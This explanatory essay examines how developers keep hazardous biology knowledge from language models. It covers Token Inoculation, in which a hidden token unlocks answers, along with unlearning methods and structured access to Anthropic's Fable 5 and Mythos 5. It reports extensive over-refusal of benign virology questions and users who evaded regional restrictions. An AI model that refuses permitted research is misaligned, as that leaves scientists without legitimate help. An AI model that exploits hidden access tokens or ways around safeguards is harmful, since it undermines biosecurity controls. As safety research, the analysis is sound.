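Even if a hazardous fact follows from benign ones, the derivation may be too long for a model to complete. If each step has a 90% chance of being right and the model can't check its work, it will get a 10-step derivation right about 35% of the time and a 30-step one about 4% of the time. A developer might then leave all the benign facts in the model.

Better reasoning weakens this reply quickly. At 99% accuracy per step, the same model would complete the 10-step derivation 90% of the time and the 30-step one 74% of the time. Checking also helps. In the experiment by Zhao, Luo and colleagues, feedback from a copy of the model raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average from 20.5% to 30.1%, although it didn't bring any additional algorithms within reach.

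Other hazardous facts may not follow from benign knowledge. People had to discover much of biology by experiment because theory doesn't determine the results, and they learn many practical details of laboratory work through trial and error. A model can test an algorithm within seconds by running it, but it can't test a biological guess that way. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* lists virology among the subjects that would be very hard to rediscover from scratch, even for AI systems that are very good at reasoning. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but it is a good reason to think that the inference argument covers less of virology than of mathematics or programming.

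Improvements in reasoning weaken this second reply less than the first, because reasoning alone cannot determine an experimental result that the premises leave open. The reply is weaker where published work contains indirect evidence of the result, as the distances did for Paris. It would also be weaker if the model could run experiments or simulate them accurately.

Removing a hazardous fact may be worthwhile even if a sufficiently good reasoner could work it out again from benign ones. Developers have been especially worried about novices, and a novice who has to guide a model through a long derivation may not notice when it goes wrong. Someone who could correct every mistake would probably need the model less. On this view, a developer can remove the hazardous fact, keep the benign ones, and accept incomplete protection.

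How much protection the difficulty of deriving a fact gives depends on the model. If the model can complete the derivation unaided, a novice can get the fact by asking. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* predicts that models will be able to rediscover more as they become more powerful. A developer relying on difficulty would therefore have to test each new model, and might have to remove more benign premises to keep the same hazardous fact out of reach.

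## Keeping the knowledge and restricting its use

If hazardous facts overlap too much with useful ones, or can be inferred from them, a developer could leave both in the model and restrict when it answers or who may ask. The model would keep all its scientific knowledge, but safeguards that block attackers also block some researchers who ask similar questions.

### Training a model on the answers it must refuse

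Models trained to refuse hazardous questions often refuse harmless ones too. For example, a model that learns to decline questions about dangerous viruses may also decline questions about ordinary ones. Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that models need to learn the hazardous answers in order to refuse precisely. A model trained only on refusals can rely on surface features, such as a question's vocabulary. If it also learns the answer, it can base its refusal on what it would have said, which the paper calls "conditioning, not suppression".

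The Token Inoculation method builds on inoculation prompting, in which a developer asks for an unwanted behaviour during training. The model learns to associate the behaviour with that request and doesn't show it without it. Token Inoculation replaces the request with a special token and has two stages.

The first stage trains the model on 5,000 papers from Li and colleagues' forget set and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. The special token appears before every sentence that a program scores as hazardous. The second stage fine-tunes the model on 2,000 questions about hazardous biology, each followed by the token and the hazardous answer. It also includes 500 of these questions without the token, each followed by a refusal, and about 7,000 ordinary conversations and questions to help preserve the model's general abilities. The developer leaves the token out when the public uses the model, so it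 refuses hazardous questions.

The program that scores the sentences is crude. It measures whether a sentence reads more like laboratory manipulation or more like clinical medicine. In a paper on Epstein–Barr virus, it marked 7 of the 18 sentences, including one about the immune cells that control the infection. A developer would want the model to discuss those cells freely. Marking a sentence doesn't delete it, so a mistake does less harm than in a data filter, but it can still make the model refuse questions about immunology. Scores on ordinary virology fell when the researchers marked 86% of the sentences instead of about 40%, and the model answered more of the hazardous questions when they marked only 25%.

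### How much biology the public version still answers

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights. The benign average in this table combines MMLU questions on biology, virology and subjects outside science:

| Version | WMDP-Bio | Benign average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |
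| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% |

Plain refusal training is the most informative comparison because it used the same kinds of examples but left out the hazardous answers. It blocked nearly everything hazardous but also lowered the model's benign score by two-fifths. The size of that loss is uncertain because its results varied widely over three runs. Token Inoculation also kept more benign knowledge than plain refusal training on the other four models tested, including Phi-4-14B, where it averaged 74.1% compared with 59.5%.

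The lead over RMU is much smaller, and part of it comes from the scoring. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that always refuses scores 0%, while one that guesses at random scores about 25%. RMU had already reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Lee, Han and Yun also rank the methods by a combined score, in which safety is the share of the original hazardous accuracy that a method removes. A model that always refuses gets 1 for safety, while a model reduced to guessing gets only 1 − 25/79.2 = 0.68, even if it retains none of the hazardous knowledge.

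The benign average also hides a loss in biology. In a separate test that presented the questions as a chat, the model's accuracy on subjects outside science rose by 10 points, but its accuracy on biology fell by 23:

| Chat test | Biology | Virology | Outside science | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.6% | 53.6% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| Token Inoculation, public version | 66.4% | 45.2% | 89.2% | 10.1% |
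| Token Inoculation, with the token | 84.9% | 53.6% | 89.1% | 80.4% |

The public version refused 20% of the biology questions and 25% of the virology questions. With the token, the same model, with unchanged weights, refused none and recovered all of the virology score and most of the biology score. The model therefore still contained nearly all of the knowledge, including some that the public couldn't access.

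### When the model has to write its own answer

Lee, Han and Yun also removed the answer options, so the model had to write a reply, and had a language model judge whether it was right:

| Version | Virology, right | Virology, refused | Hazardous, right | Hazardous, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.3% | 0% | 42.7% | 0.5% |
| Token Inoculation | 29.5% | 30.1% | 5.3% | 87.9% |
| Plain refusal training | 21.7% | 48.2% | 2.0% | 94.7% |
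| RMU | 24.7% | 0% | 8.4% | 0.4% |

Even with Token Inoculation, the model refused three in ten ordinary virology questions, which is a lot for a tool that a virologist might use every day. It still gave 86% as many right answers as the original model. If it had refused at random, it would have lost about 30% of those answers, so it probably refused more often when it would have been wrong. Plain refusal training kept 63% of the right answers and RMU kept 72%.

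A model trained with RMU almost never refuses, so it gives wrong answers where RMU has damaged its knowledge. A student may not notice that an answer about rhinoviruses is wrong, but after a refusal they would at least know to look elsewhere.

Wrong answers may also be a security problem. Three language models checked the replies to the hazardous questions for practical detail that could contribute to a biological hazard. At least one model flagged such detail in 13.8% of RMU's replies, 6.9% of Token Inoculation's and 3.5% of those from plain refusal training. The models weren't given the correct answers, so some of this detail may have been wrong and useless to an attacker. The comparison also favours the refusal methods, because the researchers retrained those models for written answers but reused the RMU model unchanged. Each result comes from a single run.

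### Whether a model refuses better when it knows more

To see why Token Inoculation refused more selectively, the researchers compared the model's internal representations of the hazardous and virology questions. The two groups overlapped heavily. The region that contained 90% of the hazardous questions also contained 43% of the virology questions.

After plain refusal training, the model's chance of refusing a question depended almost entirely on the question's position, and rose toward the hazardous end. At that end, the model was almost certain to refuse virology questions and hazardous questions alike. After Token Inoculation, it still refused nearly all the hazardous questions there, but only about a third of the virology questions.

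The researchers then tested directly whether knowledge makes refusal more precise. They trained 25 versions of the model and randomly varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%. They measured precision as

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on virology ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A selectivity of 0 means the model refuses both kinds equally often, and 1 means it refuses only the hazardous ones. In the test with written answers, selectivity was 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training. Across the 24 versions that the researchers analysed, those that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective (rank correlation 0.54). When the training answers were several sentences long, the correlation was 0.68 across 15 versions.

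This is moderately good evidence. The researchers randomized whether the training answers were correct, but not what each version knew afterward. Training on wrong answers could have made refusals less precise for reasons other than its effect on knowledge. The experiment also used only one starting model. The result does fit Rathi and Radford's finding that models trained without medical text were worse at telling branches of medicine apart.

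If the result holds more widely, removing hazardous knowledge makes it harder for a model to recognise which questions to refuse. A model that lacked the knowledge entirely would have less need to refuse, but partial removal could leave a model that still has some of the hazardous knowledge and refuses less accurately.

### The weights have to stay private

Token Inoculation offers no protection once outsiders have the weights. With the token, the model answered 80% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, about as many as the original model did. Lee, Han and Yun assume that the model runs on the provider's servers, users see only its output, and the provider controls the token. They say that a model with public weights would need additional defences.

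Typing the token into a question didn't get users past the refusals. The model refused 89% of the hazardous questions, compared with 86% normally, though it also refused more of the virology questions. This is a simple attack, and the experiments don't establish how well the refusals would withstand more elaborate ones.

Data filtering or deleting a module therefore remains the better choice for a developer that intends to publish its weights. A developer that keeps its weights private can also set limits for each user.

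### One model, two levels of access

Under structured access, the public gets a restricted version of a model and vetted researchers get a fuller one. Li and colleagues suggested such an arrangement alongside RMU. A developer could offer both versions from one set of weights by inserting the inoculation token for approved users, or by turning on a removable module as in GRAM. A developer could also lift classifier restrictions for approved users, as Anthropic did for some users in 2025. Its staff vetted these users by hand, checking whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with company policy and how well they protected information.

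In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the company planned to give selected researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards later.

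Classifiers check every request to Fable 5. If one detects restricted biology, the system passes the request to a less capable model, originally Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology blocked. The company's tests had indicated that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to develop a biological weapon. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who had no interest in biology.

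The company admits that purpose is hard to judge from a request. One of its examples is the blood-pressure drug captopril, which scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company therefore adds a safety margin, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely benign. Data filters involve the same trade-off.

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the classifier with more detailed rules about benign uses, and reported that this reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the 85% as the reduction for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The figure therefore suggests an improvement for students and patients, but it doesn't measure any improvement for researchers. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, and Anthropic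 wrote in August that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

In September 2026, researchers got a separate means of access, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but has safeguards designed for professional research. At first, only some US organisations had access to it. By November, life scientists could apply to use the newest version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

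### What the restrictions cost legitimate researchers

The evidence of harm to research consists mostly of individual reports. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* describes users whose benign requests triggered the safeguards, with some sessions stopping partway through a task. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a harmless request about an uploaded virology paper could conceivably trigger a switch to another model. Anthropic also charges for some biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, and says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks.

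*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) gives a more detailed example. Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about a technique that selectively breaks open human cells. It is used in clinical metagenomics, which identifies microbes in patient samples from their genetic material. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and four models whose weights anyone can download answered. Quick, a molecular biologist who knows the technique well, scored Opus 5's answer at 75% and the open models' answers between 60% and 85%.

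That is one question marked by one expert, so it doesn't measure how often biologists are refused. It does show that a user sent to a weaker model may still not get an answer, because the Opus models have their own safeguards. The safeguards were also inconsistent. bede.im reports that Claude refused test questions about the structure of DNA in the same week that Opus freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses.

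The restriction barely lowers scores on broad benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervene. The 0.7-point difference is small for science as a whole, but it would be much larger for a virologist whose daily questions fall in the restricted area.

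Even people with scientific credentials can be hard to classify. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its five case studies were working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic blocked multiple accounts but couldn't be certain whether the users intended harm, and some may have been doing legitimate research.

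### Who bears the loss

Unlearning virology removes that knowledge for everyone who uses the resulting weights, including vaccine researchers. With structured access, a vetted vaccine researcher can keep nearly all of it, and the loss falls on people without approval. They include students with advanced questions, independent scientists, doctors and small laboratories that can't easily satisfy a vetting process. In September 2026, they also included biologists at almost any institution outside the United States.

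Approval has drawbacks too. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, which may rule them out for a laboratory with confidential patient records. Approved users can also lose access. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time in 2026, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved it. A laboratory that relied on the model would have had to stop work or switch to another model.

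Mistakenly blocking harmless questions is easier to reverse than damaging the weights. Anthropic cut the number of blocked questions about everyday biology within two months by retraining a small classifier, without having to reteach the main model any biology. A developer that had removed the same material from its model would have had to restore it, perhaps along with some of the hazardous knowledge.

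People without approval lose less because they can also turn to open models, as Constantinides and Quick did. Attackers can do the same, so how much a restriction protects the public depends partly on how far open models lag behind the restricted one at hazardous tasks. A harmless question about patient samples can't measure that gap.
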